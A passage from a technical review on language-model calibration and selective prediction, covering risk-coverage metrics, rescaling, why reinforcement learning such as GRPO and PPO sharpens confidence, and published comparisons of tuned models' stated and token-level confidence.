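At 40% coverage, B answers the 40 questions it is most confident about and gets 8 wrong, while C's 40 answers must be drawn from the 80 it gives at confidence 0.98, of which 28 (35%) are wrong. Above 40% coverage, B must add answers that are wrong 70% of the time, so its selective risk at coverage c is 0.7 − 0.2/c. This equals C's 0.35 at c = 0.2/0.35, or about 57%. C has the lower ECE (0.364 against 0.436) and the higher accuracy, but B has the lower error rate for a user who wants fewer than 57 of the 100 questions answered.

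*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares each curve with an ideal one, in which confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one. For a model with accuracy a, the ideal error is zero when coverage c is at most a, and 1 − a/c when coverage is higher. At 40% coverage all three models could in principle have no errors, so B's error is 20 percentage points above the ideal and C's is 35 points above it. At full coverage each model matches its ideal, because it answers every question.

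*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) shows how to choose a confidence threshold that keeps a model's error rate below a target on the examples it answers. The algorithm sorts labelled examples by confidence and searches for the lowest threshold at which an upper bound on the true error rate, computed from the binomial distribution, stays under the target. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the network was about 94% accurate. With a target of 1% error and a 0.1% chance that the guarantee fails, it answered 79% of new test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. The method needs confidence only to rank the examples, but it assumes that future examples come from the same source as the labelled ones.

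A guarantee of this kind requires more questions than many mathematics benchmarks contain. Even if a model answered every problem in a 30-problem AIME benchmark correctly, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be 9.5%. Lowering the bound to 5% would require 59 correct answers with no errors.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points, and abstaining earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

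p − (1 − p)L

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining scores 0. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − L(1 − p), which is positive when p > L/(1 + L). This threshold is 0.5 for L = 1, 0.75 for L = 3, and 0.9 for L = 9. A model whose confidence equals its chance of being right can apply the rule directly. An overconfident model will give answers that it should have withheld.

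The next table shows total scores on the 100 questions, with the number of questions answered in brackets. The last two rows replace each confidence with the accuracy of its group, the repair described earlier for B. For C, this changes 0.98 to 0.65 and 0.90 to 0.40.

| Model | L = 1, threshold 0.5 | L = 3, threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 24 (40) | 8 (40) |
| B | 0 (100) | −100 (100) |
| C | 20 (100) | −60 (100) |
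| B, corrected | 24 (40) | 8 (40) |
| C, corrected | 24 (80) | 0 (none) |

With L = 3, B answers every question and loses 100 points, although it ranks its answers just as well as A does. Correcting B's confidence alone raises its score to A's. The same correction makes C abstain from every question, because no group of its answers is accurate enough to be worth giving when L = 3. Abstaining saves C from losing 60 points.

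If the coverage is fixed, only the order of the confidence values matters, not their accuracy or the costs. Someone who has time to check 60 of the 100 answers by hand can sort all 100 by confidence, accept the top 40, and check the rest. Models A and B would give them the same 40 answers to accept.

The choice of approach depends on what an application's users know. Geifman and El-Yaniv set a target error rate because it is hard to assign a numerical penalty to an autopilot handing control back to the driver. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes this alternative as maximising coverage while keeping selective risk under a limit. It requires neither penalties nor calibrated confidence, but it still requires labelled questions to find the cutoff for answering that keeps risk under the limit.

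### Summarising the whole curve

Researchers often summarize the risk–coverage curve by its average height, which equals the area under the curve (AURC). A lower AURC is better. A and B both have an AURC of 0.317, and C has 0.355. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that AURC gives too much weight to errors at the highest confidence. At low coverage the model has answered only a few questions, so a single error makes selective risk very high. In a test of 100 questions, an error in the most confident answer adds about 7 times as much to AURC as an error in the 50th.

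They propose dividing the number of wrong answers given by the number of all questions, instead of only the answered ones, and averaging that over coverage. The result, AUGRC (the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve), has a simple formula when answers are either right or wrong:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

where acc is accuracy. The error in the most confident answer now counts about twice as much as the one in the 50th. AUGRC is half the probability that, of two random answers, either both are wrong or one is wrong and has higher confidence than the right one. (Traub and colleagues leave out the "half" in their description, but their formula implies it.)

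For A and B, the formula gives 0.26 × 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.190. For C, it gives 0.417 × 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.180. So B is better than C by AURC but slightly worse by AUGRC. Such reversals also occur with real models. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets.

The argument for AUGRC is convincing for general benchmarking, because AUGRC always improves when either accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same. AURC does not always do so. But both scores average over coverage levels that a particular user may never choose. A user who will accept only the 40 most confident answers learns more from the error rates at 40% coverage (20% and 35%) than from either average.

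### What rescaling can repair

Replacing each of B's confidences with its group's accuracy is an example of rescaling. Rescaling uses labelled questions to fit an increasing function that maps each confidence to a more accurate one. It can undo any rise in confidence that keeps the answers in the same order, and it doesn't change AUROC or the risk–coverage curve. It cannot separate right and wrong answers that training has given the same confidence, as in model C.

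Not every rescaling function works. A common choice is temperature scaling, which divides the logits (the scores that a network turns into probabilities) by a constant. If we treat B's confidence as a yes-or-no probability and divide its log odds by a constant, 0.90 can fall towards 0.5 but never below it, and it has to reach 0.30. Adding a constant as well solves this. Multiplying B's log odds by 0.93 and subtracting 2.89 gives 0.80 and 0.30. Sorting confidences into a few bins and giving every answer in a bin the same value can do harm, because it loses the order inside each bin.

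Rabanser and Papernot tested the distinction on CIFAR-100 with three networks of different sizes. Temperature scaling lowered ECE but left the distance from the ideal curve nearly unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced that distance the most, since averaging can change the order of the answers by confidence. Most of their evidence is from images, but for any model, keeping the same order necessarily keeps the same set of accepted answers at each coverage.

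A low AUROC shows that this measure of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones poorly, but the model may still have the information needed to tell them apart. Agreement between samples, or asking the model to rate its own answer, may separate them better. Both are worth trying before concluding that training removed the information.

AUROC can also fall when nothing has become worse for the user. Suppose model A learned to solve 30 of the 42 questions it got wrong at confidence 0.30, and its confidences stayed the same. Both of its confidence groups would then be 80% accurate, and its AUROC would drop from 0.74 to 0.5. But its selective risk would be 20% at every coverage, which is the same as before up to 40% coverage and much lower above it. When accuracy changes during training, one should therefore compare the risk–coverage curves before deciding that separation is lost. Separation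 does get worse between B and C, as shown by the rise in error at 40% coverage from 20% to 35%.

Changing a language model's temperature never changes which option is most probable for a single question. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that no other linear rescaling of the logits always preserves the most probable option. However, changing the temperature can change the order of confidence between questions. Suppose one question has option probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. The first has the higher top probability. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, the top probabilities become 0.51 and 0.63, so the second question now has the higher one.

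With text, changing the temperature can reorder even two answers to the same question, because the model applies the temperature to each token separately. Suppose answer X begins with a token of probability 0.55 and answer Y begins with the only alternative, at 0.45. X's second token has probability 0.50, with one alternative, and Y's has probability 0.60, with four alternatives at 0.10 each. X is the more probable answer overall, at 0.275 to Y's 0.270. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises Y's second token to 0.90 but leaves X's at 0.50, which puts Y ahead, at 0.36 to X's 0.30. Applying the temperature to whole answers instead, by squaring their probabilities, would have kept X ahead.

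Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call token-by-token temperature scaling myopic. They fine-tuned models to approximate temperature scaling over whole sequences instead, and report a 10% improvement in accuracy on a multiple-choice analogy task. AUROC based on token probabilities can therefore depend on the temperature used to compute them. A fair comparison of two models uses the same temperature for both, and if the difference between them is small, it would be sensible to repeat the comparison at several temperatures.

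## Theory: why rewarding correct answers can raise confidence in wrong ones

A model that has to commit to one answer does best to give the likeliest candidate every time, as with the biased coin earlier. Suppose that on some class of questions answer a is right 70% of the time and answer b is right 30% of the time, and that the model can't tell which case it is in. If it writes a with probability q, its accuracy is

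0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The expected reward rises linearly with q, so rewarding correct answers favours raising q all the way to 1. The chance that a is right remains 0.7, so the model's confidence in a should also be 0.7.

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text, instead maximises expected log probability. If a and b appear in the text in a 70:30 ratio, this is 0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.7. If z is the log odds of q, the gradient of expected log probability with respect to z is 0.7 − q, which moves q towards 0.7. The gradient of accuracy is 0.4q(1 − q), which is positive for every q between 0 and 1, so training on accuracy keeps raising q. A KL penalty with coefficient β would stop the rise short of 1, because the penalised objective is highest where the log odds equal their starting value plus 0.4/β. Starting from 0.7, q would end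 at 0.78 with β = 1 and at 0.99 with β = 0.1.

In mathematics, the 70% describes a set of questions that look alike to the model, on which the same approach works 70% of the time. It can't describe a single question, such as how many divisors 360 has, because the answer is certainly 24. With enough training the model may learn to tell the training questions apart, but it will still meet new ones that it can't tell apart.

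Wagner and Abend conclude that output probability should not be read as confidence when a model has learned to give the best response. For the two to match, the model's estimate of the odds must be right, and the model must sample its answers in proportion to that estimate. A reward for accuracy discourages such sampling even if the estimate is perfect. They therefore call the usual diagnosis of overconfidence a "category error" and treat published findings of overconfidence as evidence for their framework. That evidence is fairly weak, because a model whose estimates were too high would produce the same findings.

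People still use output probability because it takes little compute and often ranks answers well, while stated confidence, as Wang and colleagues point out, is sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Ma and colleagues' results favour output probability for ranking. After GRPO training, its AUROC over their mathematics benchmarks was 0.749, against 0.532 for stated confidence. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, stated confidence scored 0.475, slightly worse than chance. These results are compatible with Wagner and Abend's objection to reading output probability as the probability of being correct, because ranking answers doesn't require that reading.

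The two-answer model suggests why a model's confidence can still rank its answers well after it becomes overconfident. Suppose the better answer is right 90% of the time in one class of questions and 60% of the time in another, and both classes start at q = 0.5 with separate log odds. At the same q, the accuracy gradient is four times as large in the first class, so q reaches 0.986 there by the time it reaches 0.936 in the second. The model is then overconfident in both classes, but it still gives the more reliable answers higher probability. After a hundred times as much training, q is 0.9999 in the first class and 0.9995 in the second, and a small disturbance could reverse their order.

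### The collapse proposition

Ma and colleagues offer a more general argument that rewarding correctness leads to overconfidence. For a fixed question, expected accuracy is the total probability of all the correct solutions:

J = Σ p(y), summed over correct solutions y

J is linear in the probabilities, which must be nonnegative and add up to 1. It therefore always reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of allowed probabilities, where a single solution has probability 1. The paper's Proposition 4.1 states that, without a term that rewards entropy, any optimal distribution puts all the probability on one correct solution.

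The proposition is wrong as stated, because the objective permits collapse onto one solution but does not require it. A linear function can reach its maximum at several corners, and then every mixture of those corners is optimal too. Suppose one correct solution to the divisor question factorises 360 and another lists all its divisors. A model that always factorises has J = 1, and so does a model that uses each method half the time, although their entropies over the two solutions are 0 and 0.69. The detailed proof in the appendix includes the fact that any distribution over correct solutions achieves the same value, but it arrives at a single solution because it then covers only optima at corners.

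With a KL penalty, there would be a single optimal policy, and it would not be collapsed. It would multiply each solution's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescale the results to add up to 1, so correct solutions would keep their original proportions relative to one another. Ma and colleagues trained without this penalty, so every way of dividing the probability among correct solutions is equally optimal.

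The earlier example with answers a and b requires collapse. The model must treat a whole class of questions alike, and the expected rewards are 0.7 for a and 0.3 for b, so only q = 1 maximises accuracy. The model can still spread its probability over any number of solutions that end in a.

The proposition also does not by itself imply overconfidence, because a model that puts probability 1 on a correct solution is perfectly calibrated on that question. To explain confident errors, Ma and colleagues add that a model's logits are continuous functions of its input, so very high confidence on a training question should extend to similar inputs, some of which have different answers. This is plausible, but they don't test it. Continuity alone only guarantees high confidence in some neighbourhood of each training question, and that neighbourhood could be too small to contain any other question.

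### How entropy falls

The objective may give two correct solutions the same score, but gradient ascent doesn't treat them equally. Suppose correct solutions X and Y have probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong solution has 0.6. Each has its own logit. The expected reward is 0.4, and the gradient for each logit is the solution's probability times its reward minus 0.4:

- X: 0.3 × 0.6 = +0.18
- Y: 0.1 × 0.6 = +0.06
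- wrong: 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.24

X's logit rises three times as fast as Y's because X is three times as probable. If training follows this gradient in small steps until the wrong solution's probability falls to 1%, X ends up with 95% and Y with 4%. The ratio of X to Y grows from 3:1 to 24:1, even though moving probability between them doesn't change the expected reward.

The same thing happens at the level of tokens. If training changes the logit of each token v by a small amount dz(v), the probabilities change by

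dp(v) = p(v) × (dz(v) − average of dz)

where the average weights each token by its probability. Substituting this into the definition of entropy gives

dH = −Cov(log p, dz)

with the covariance weighted in the same way. Entropy falls when the logits that rise most belong to tokens that are already probable. In the basic policy gradient, dz(v) is proportional to p(v) × A(v), where A(v) is the average advantage of answers that continue with v. In a variant called the natural gradient, it is proportional to A(v) alone, so the fall in entropy is proportional to the covariance between log probability and advantage. Jin and colleagues credit this covariance account to Liu (2025) and to Cui and colleagues (2025).

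Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and that 70% of answers continuing with the first are correct, compared with 20% for the second. The average reward is 0.6, so the advantages are +0.1 and −0.4, and the basic gradient changes the logits by +0.08 and −0.08 per unit of step size. Entropy falls at a rate of 0.035. If the success rates were swapped, entropy would initially rise at the same rate. It would peak when the second token's probability reached one half, then fall towards zero. Entropy can therefore increase early in training, but without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus it ends up low wherever one token leads to more correct answers than the other.

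Jin and colleagues attribute most of the loss of entropy to tokens with positive advantages. A positive advantage A raises the sampled token's logit by A(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, and lowers every other token's logit by A times its own probability. They argue that because probable tokens are sampled more often, positive advantages concentrate probability on them, while negative advantages spread it out.

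This argument does not account for gains and losses that cancel. With an advantage of A, a token with probability 0.8 gains 0.2A in the 80% of cases where the model samples it, but loses 0.8A in the other 20%. If every sampled token had the same advantage, the average change would be zero. Probable tokens gain on average only if they also have higher advantages, so the effect again depends on the covariance. Moreover, raising the probability of right answers to a question and lowering that of wrong ones both move the expected probabilities for that question in the same direction.

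Yet the experiment supports their conclusion. Training only on tokens with non-negative advantages produced the lowest entropy of all their variants, and training only on non-positive ones produced the highest. Clipping may explain part of the difference. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.05 stops receiving positive updates from a batch once it passes 0.06, but a token at 0.9 can never rise by 20%, so its positive updates continue. For negative updates, the rare token reaches its limit at 0.04 after a small change in its logit, while the common one can fall to 0.72. Clipping therefore makes positive updates favour common tokens and negative updates work against them. But entropy also fell steeply when Jin and colleagues made only one update per batch, where clipping has no effect because no probability has changed since sampling. The covariance is the more likely explanation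 in that case.

These mechanisms can raise the mean log probability of a wrong answer even while training lowers the probability of its mistake. Suppose a wrong solution has 1,000 tokens, each with log probability −0.020, and shares 980 of them with correct solutions. Training raises the shared tokens to −0.010 and lowers the other 20 to −0.320, which takes their probability from 0.98 to 0.73. The mean log probability is now

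(980 × (−0.010) + 20 × (−0.320)) / 1,000 = −0.0162

The average has risen from −0.020, so by this measure the model is more confident in the wrong solution, although it is less likely to make the mistake. The numbers are invented, and how much real solutions share in this way has to be measured.

### Groups with no correct answer

If all the answers in a group are wrong, every reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Training on that group therefore doesn't correct the model, however confident its wrong answers are.

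This matters most when the model is confidently wrong. If it makes the same factorisation mistake every time, GRPO has no correct answer to compare the mistake with. The chance that a group of 8 answers contains no correct one is (1 − s)⁸, where s is the model's success rate on the question. This is 17% for s = 0.20, 66% for s = 0.05 and 92% for s = 0.01.

One correct answer in the group restores the signal, but the push against each wrong answer is still weak. Each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38 when 1 answer is right and 7 are wrong, compared with −2.65 for the single wrong answer when 7 are right. The total push against wrong answers is the same in both groups, but in the first it is divided among seven answers. A term that scored confidence directly, such as the Brier score, would give a wrong answer with confidence 0.98 a score of 0.96 regardless of the other answers in the group.

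The model's confidence can change even on questions whose groups are always wrong and so have zero advantages, because updates from other questions change the same parameters. If those updates make the model's predictions sharper in general, its confidence in the uncorrected wrong answers will rise too. Jin and colleagues provide indirect evidence by measuring the model's entropy over the tokens of its prompts, which GRPO does not train it to predict. During training on mathematics, this prompt entropy fell on competition problems from AIME 2024 and, by less, on prompts from IF-Eval, a benchmark for following instructions. So sharpening spreads beyond the text that receives the updates. It may also spread to wrong answers on questions whose groups are always wrong, but this is an inference. A direct test would fix a set of such answers before training and track their log probabilities, using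 only questions for which the model never produces a correct answer.

### GRPO as a pairwise loss

Wang and colleagues study the problem using AUROC, which depends on whether right answers have higher log probabilities than wrong ones. Their Theorem 3 shows that GRPO's update is also the gradient of a loss on pairs of answers. The theorem applies to GRPO without division by the standard deviation, so it doesn't cover that step's own effect on calibration.

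Let ℓᵢ be the mean log probability of answer i, rᵢ its reward and r̄ the group's mean reward. Leaving clipping aside, GRPO follows the expected value of

(1/G) Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ℓᵢ

where G is the group size and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Expanding the products shows that

Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ℓᵢ = (1/G) Σ (rᵢ − rⱼ)(∇ℓᵢ − ∇ℓⱼ)

where the sum on the right runs over all pairs i < j. Pairs with equal rewards drop out. In the group with 2 right and 6 wrong answers, 12 of the 28 pairs remain. Each right answer is in 6 of them and each wrong answer is in 2, so their weights are 6/8 = 0.75 and −2/8 = −0.25. These match the rewards minus the mean.

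Answers to the same question come from the same distribution, so every pair has the same expected contribution. The update is therefore (G − 1)/(2G) times

E[(r₁ − r₂)(∇ℓ₁ − ∇ℓ₂)] = ∇E[(r₁ − r₂)(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)]

When one answer is right and the other wrong, (r₁ − r₂)(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) is the gap t = ℓ(right) − ℓ(wrong). A GRPO step therefore increases the average gap, which is equivalent to reducing the loss φ(t) = −t. AUROC instead measures how often t is positive.

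The last equation holds only if the sampling distribution is fixed. During training, the model generates the answers, so differentiating the expectation on the right would add a term for how the parameters affect which answers appear. The theorem therefore describes each update, but GRPO doesn't minimise a single linear loss throughout training. Each update is also an ordinary step towards higher expected accuracy, at least when all answers have the same length. The fact that the update can be written as a pairwise loss doesn't show that GRPO has stopped optimising accuracy.

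The relevant score also depends on how an implementation averages its loss. Wang and colleagues divide each answer's contribution by its length, which produces the mean log probability. Jin and colleagues divide by the total number of tokens in the group, so the same derivation gives gaps in total log probability, which tends to be lower for longer answers. A guarantee about one score would not automatically apply to the other.

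### Why the linear loss gives no guarantee

Training on AUROC directly is difficult because AUROC jumps whenever two answers change order, so people usually replace it with a smoother loss on the gap t. Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, call such a loss consistent if, for every data distribution and every sequence of scoring functions, AUROC approaches its highest possible value whenever the expected loss approaches its lowest possible value. They show in Theorem 2 that a loss φ is consistent if it is convex, differentiable and non-increasing, with φ′(0) < 0. Wang and colleagues quote these conditions and then prove that φ(t) = −t is inconsistent.

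But φ(t) = −t meets all of these conditions. A straight line is convex and differentiable, and its slope is −1 everywhere. The quoted theorem therefore implies that the loss is consistent, which contradicts Theorem 3.

The proof of inconsistency starts with any scores that have a positive average gap but do not rank every pair correctly. Multiplying them all by a positive constant α leaves the ranking, and therefore AUROC, unchanged. The average gap grows in proportion to α, so as α increases, the linear loss falls toward its lowest possible value, minus infinity, while AUROC never improves.

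The missing condition appears to be a lower bound on φ. Wang and colleagues copied the theorem correctly, since Gao and Zhou's statement doesn't include one either. But the losses to which Gao and Zhou apply it, including the exponential loss e^(−t) and the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−t)), are never below zero, so requiring a lower bound would exclude −t and keep all of them. Arguably, the definition of consistency makes sense only when the lowest expected loss is finite, in which case it doesn't cover −t. A lower bound isn't sufficient without the other conditions. Gao and Zhou prove that the hinge loss max(0, 1 − t), which is never below zero but isn't differentiable at t = 1, is inconsistent.

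The missing bound has a practical meaning, because a large gap in one pair can make up for a wrong order in another. Suppose pair A has gap 10 and pair B has gap −1, so AUROC is 0.5. A single parameter θ controls both:

gap A = 10 + 3θ

gap B = −1 − θ

The average gap is 4.5 + θ, so increasing θ always lowers the linear loss. At θ = 5 the gaps are 25 and −6, and B has moved further from the right order. The logistic loss is already close to zero for pair A, so widening that gap barely lowers it. Its minimum is at θ ≈ −2.4, where the gaps are about 2.7 and 1.4 and AUROC is 1. The example depends on θ linking the two pairs. If the gaps could move independently, minimising the linear loss would increase both at the same rate and soon put B in the right order.

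Logistic loss also limits the share of misordered pairs before training has converged. Wang and colleagues take this bound from Gao and Zhou for the case where each answer is definitely right or wrong, as with a reliable checker. When a pair has the wrong order, t is at most 0 and its logistic loss is at least ln 2, so the share of misordered pairs can't exceed the average loss divided by ln 2. For example, an average loss of 0.1 guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.856. The linear loss has no similar bound, because a few very large gaps can make its average arbitrarily low.

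AUROC doesn't have to fall just because improvement isn't guaranteed. It stays the same in the scaling argument, and the linear loss could raise it in other cases. Wang and colleagues overstate their result in the abstract, writing that GRPO's way of computing advantages "inevitably misaligns optimization gradients with calibration". In the body they say only that improvement isn't guaranteed. They attribute the decline in their own runs to GRPO overfitting easy samples and sharpening the output distribution, an explanation that doesn't follow from the theorem.

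The theorem also doesn't explain why Jin and colleagues saw the gap narrow. A small enough step along GRPO's gradient widens the average gap on the answers used to compute that gradient, but after training, the gap between newly sampled right and wrong answers was smaller. One possible reason is that wrong answers that have become very improbable rarely appear in the new samples. Another is that log probabilities cannot exceed zero. If right and wrong answers both average above −0.05 after training, their averages differ by less than 0.05, even if the gap was much larger before.

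## Comparisons of finished models

The earliest evidence that reinforcement learning harms calibration came from testing models before and after tuning. These tests show how a finished model behaves, but they rarely isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Developers usually also add supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), new data and a new prompt format between pretraining and release, and any of these can change the model's probabilities. The result also depends on whether confidence is measured by token probabilities, agreement between samples or a confidence score written in the model's answer.

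### One temperature for an RLHF model

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, most of them pretrained without further tuning. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and used the probability of each letter as the confidence in that option. This avoids the problem that the same answer can be worded in many ways. The largest pretrained models were well calibrated in this format.

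"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" includes a brief side experiment on a model that Anthropic had tuned with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model was very poorly calibrated, but applying a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. A temperature this high makes the probabilities less extreme. If one option has probability 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, the first drops to 0.68.

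A single temperature works if tuning has stretched all the log probabilities by about the same factor. RLHF with a KL penalty could do this if the reward equaled k log p for each starting probability p. The optimal policy described earlier would then be proportional to p^(1 + k/β), and a temperature of 1 + k/β would restore the original probabilities exactly. Real reward models also respond to tone, length and other features that have no fixed relation to the starting probabilities, so there is no reason to expect an exact repair. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't fix.

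Calibration also depended on the prompt. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, and showing the model five solved examples improved calibration. If a study gave solved examples to the pretrained model but not to the tuned one, its results would therefore mix the effect of the prompt with the effect of tuning.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

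The best-known comparison is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Each plots the probability the model gave to answer options A to D on part of MMLU against the share of options at about that probability that were correct. The pretrained model's curve is almost on the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007, which rose to 0.074 after post-training.

The second figure seems to be an average over all four options rather than over chosen answers, which makes it look small. If the model's confidence in its first choice is too high by g, its confidence in the other three is too low by g in total. The average error per option is then 2g/4, or half of g. On this reading, GPT-4's overconfidence in its chosen answers rose from 1 or 2 percentage points to about 15. Its accuracy on the full MMLU was 86%, and a model that accurate would have an ECE of about 0.07 if it put all its probability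 on its first choice. So after post-training, GPT-4 may have been about as overconfident as a model with its accuracy can be.

The tuned model's worse calibration probably isn't due to lost knowledge, because OpenAI found that the pretrained and tuned models did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. But the plots don't include a version with only supervised fine-tuning, so they can't show how much of the decline in calibration came from reinforcement learning.

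*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* partly fills this gap by comparing three related models: Mistral-7B, which is an open pretrained model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and that fine-tuned version after Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated, so the miscalibration in this family came mainly from preference training. According to the paper, this is because pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use a proper loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, and DPO does not. However, DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs rather than answers the model samples during training, so the result may not apply to other kinds of reinforcement learning.

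### Asking tuned models for a number

Even if tuning distorts a model's probabilities, the model might still state a sensible confidence when asked. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Just Ask for Calibration* on ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge) and SciQ (school science), and all 817 from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

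"Just Ask for Calibration" compares models' stated confidence with the share of 10 samples per question that gave the most common answer. The study is often summarised as a comparison with token probabilities, but many of the models didn't provide them. It does report log probabilities for Llama-70B, and RLHF generally made their calibration worse.

The table gives their results on SciQ. Selective accuracy is the average accuracy over all levels of coverage, so higher is better. With four guesses, the model gives a probability for each guess, and its most probable guess counts as its answer.

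| Model | ECE, agreement | ECE, stated, one guess | ECE, stated, four guesses | Selective accuracy, agreement | Selective accuracy, stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 | 0.752 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 | 0.820 | 0.815 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 | 0.786 | 0.667 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 | 0.762 | 0.711 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 | 0.707 | 0.648 |

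Asking for four guesses greatly lowered ECE, perhaps because it makes the model consider alternatives before choosing a number. But selective accuracy was lower than with agreement for four of the five models. Part of this difference may arise because the most common of 10 answers is often more accurate than a single answer. Even so, the table gives little reason to think that stated confidence ranks answers better than agreement does. Its main advantage is that its values are closer to the models' actual accuracy.

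Some of that advantage comes from how the study measured agreement. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common answer in 10 samples will have an average share of 0.62, which overstates the model's confidence of 0.5. Tian and colleagues tried 20 samples with ChatGPT and saw no meaningful improvement, so this bias probably explains only a small part of the result. The Claude models' default setting also raised agreement above what the models' own probabilities imply, because it sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 70% of the probability. Any token with a probability above 0.7 would then appear every time.

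The paper's definition of ECE also needs correcting before anyone compares its figures with others. It describes ECE as an average "(squared)" error, but the published values can't be averages of squared errors. Squared calibration error is one part of the Brier score, so it can't be larger than the Brier score. But for Claude 1 on TruthfulQA, with confidence expressed in words such as "likely", the paper gives an ECE of 0.358 and a Brier score of 0.340, both after temperature scaling. The figures are more likely to be ordinary ECE or its root-mean-square version.

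### Reward models prefer high stated confidence

Reward models could teach a language model to overstate its confidence if they give higher scores to answers that sound certain. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this with RewardBench, a set of nearly 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They added an instruction to each prompt asking for a confidence score, and a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each answer. High confidence was a random whole number from 7 to 10, and low confidence was one from 0 to 3.

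They tested ArmoRM and a Llama-3 reward model, both of which score answers for PPO training, and Tulu-2-DPO, a language model whose probabilities can serve as a reward. The table shows how often each model made the choice in the first column.

| Choice | ArmoRM | Llama-3 reward model | Tulu-2-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer with high confidence over the same answer with low confidence | 97% | 97% | 60% |
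| Worse answer with high confidence over the same answer with low confidence | 87% | 94% | 59% |
| Worse answer over better answer, no confidence lines | 8% | 17% | 25% |
| Worse answer with high confidence over better answer with low confidence | 59% | 52% | 36% |

ArmoRM and the Llama-3 reward model preferred high confidence almost as often on the worse answers as on the better ones, where that preference is reasonable. ArmoRM chose the worse answer 8% of the time without the confidence lines, but 59% of the time when the worse answer had high confidence and the better one had low confidence. Tulu-2-DPO showed a much weaker form of the same bias.

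In RewardBench, though, a worse answer isn't necessarily wrong. Leng and colleagues show an example in which the rejected answer explains how to clean and polish a car. The advice looks sound, though brief, so high confidence in it would not be a mistake. The test would be more convincing if it used only questions whose answers a checker could mark right or wrong.

When Leng and colleagues removed the added instruction asking for a confidence score and kept only the confidence lines, all the reward models they tested were still biased toward high confidence, but less strongly. Ordinary RLHF prompts don't usually ask for a confidence score, so this weaker bias is probably closer to what happens in practice.

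### Stated confidence before and after PPO

Leng and colleagues tested how such a reward model affects a language model by running PPO with 20,480 prompts on supervised fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. This comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning better than the GPT-4 plots do, because each model differs from its starting point only by the PPO stage. In a second version of the training, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score, and the reward model scored the whole reply, including that number.

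They then tested the models on six datasets, including GSM8K, SciQ and TruthfulQA. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 10, either after answering directly or after chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning first. The following table averages the published results over the six datasets. The first number in each cell is ECE and the second is accuracy plus ECE.

| Model and prompt | Before PPO | After ordinary PPO | After PPO with confidence prompts |
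|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, direct | 0.426 / 0.941 | 0.411 / 0.952 | 0.459 / 0.997 |
| Llama-3-8B, chain-of-thought | 0.348 / 0.930 | 0.298 / 0.942 | 0.348 / 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B, direct | 0.396 / 0.947 | 0.401 / 0.958 | 0.412 / 0.966 |
| Mistral-7B, chain-of-thought | 0.342 / 0.961 | 0.337 / 0.970 | 0.333 / 0.971 |

The second number is an upper limit on the average stated confidence. It is probably also a good estimate of it, because the models were so overconfident.

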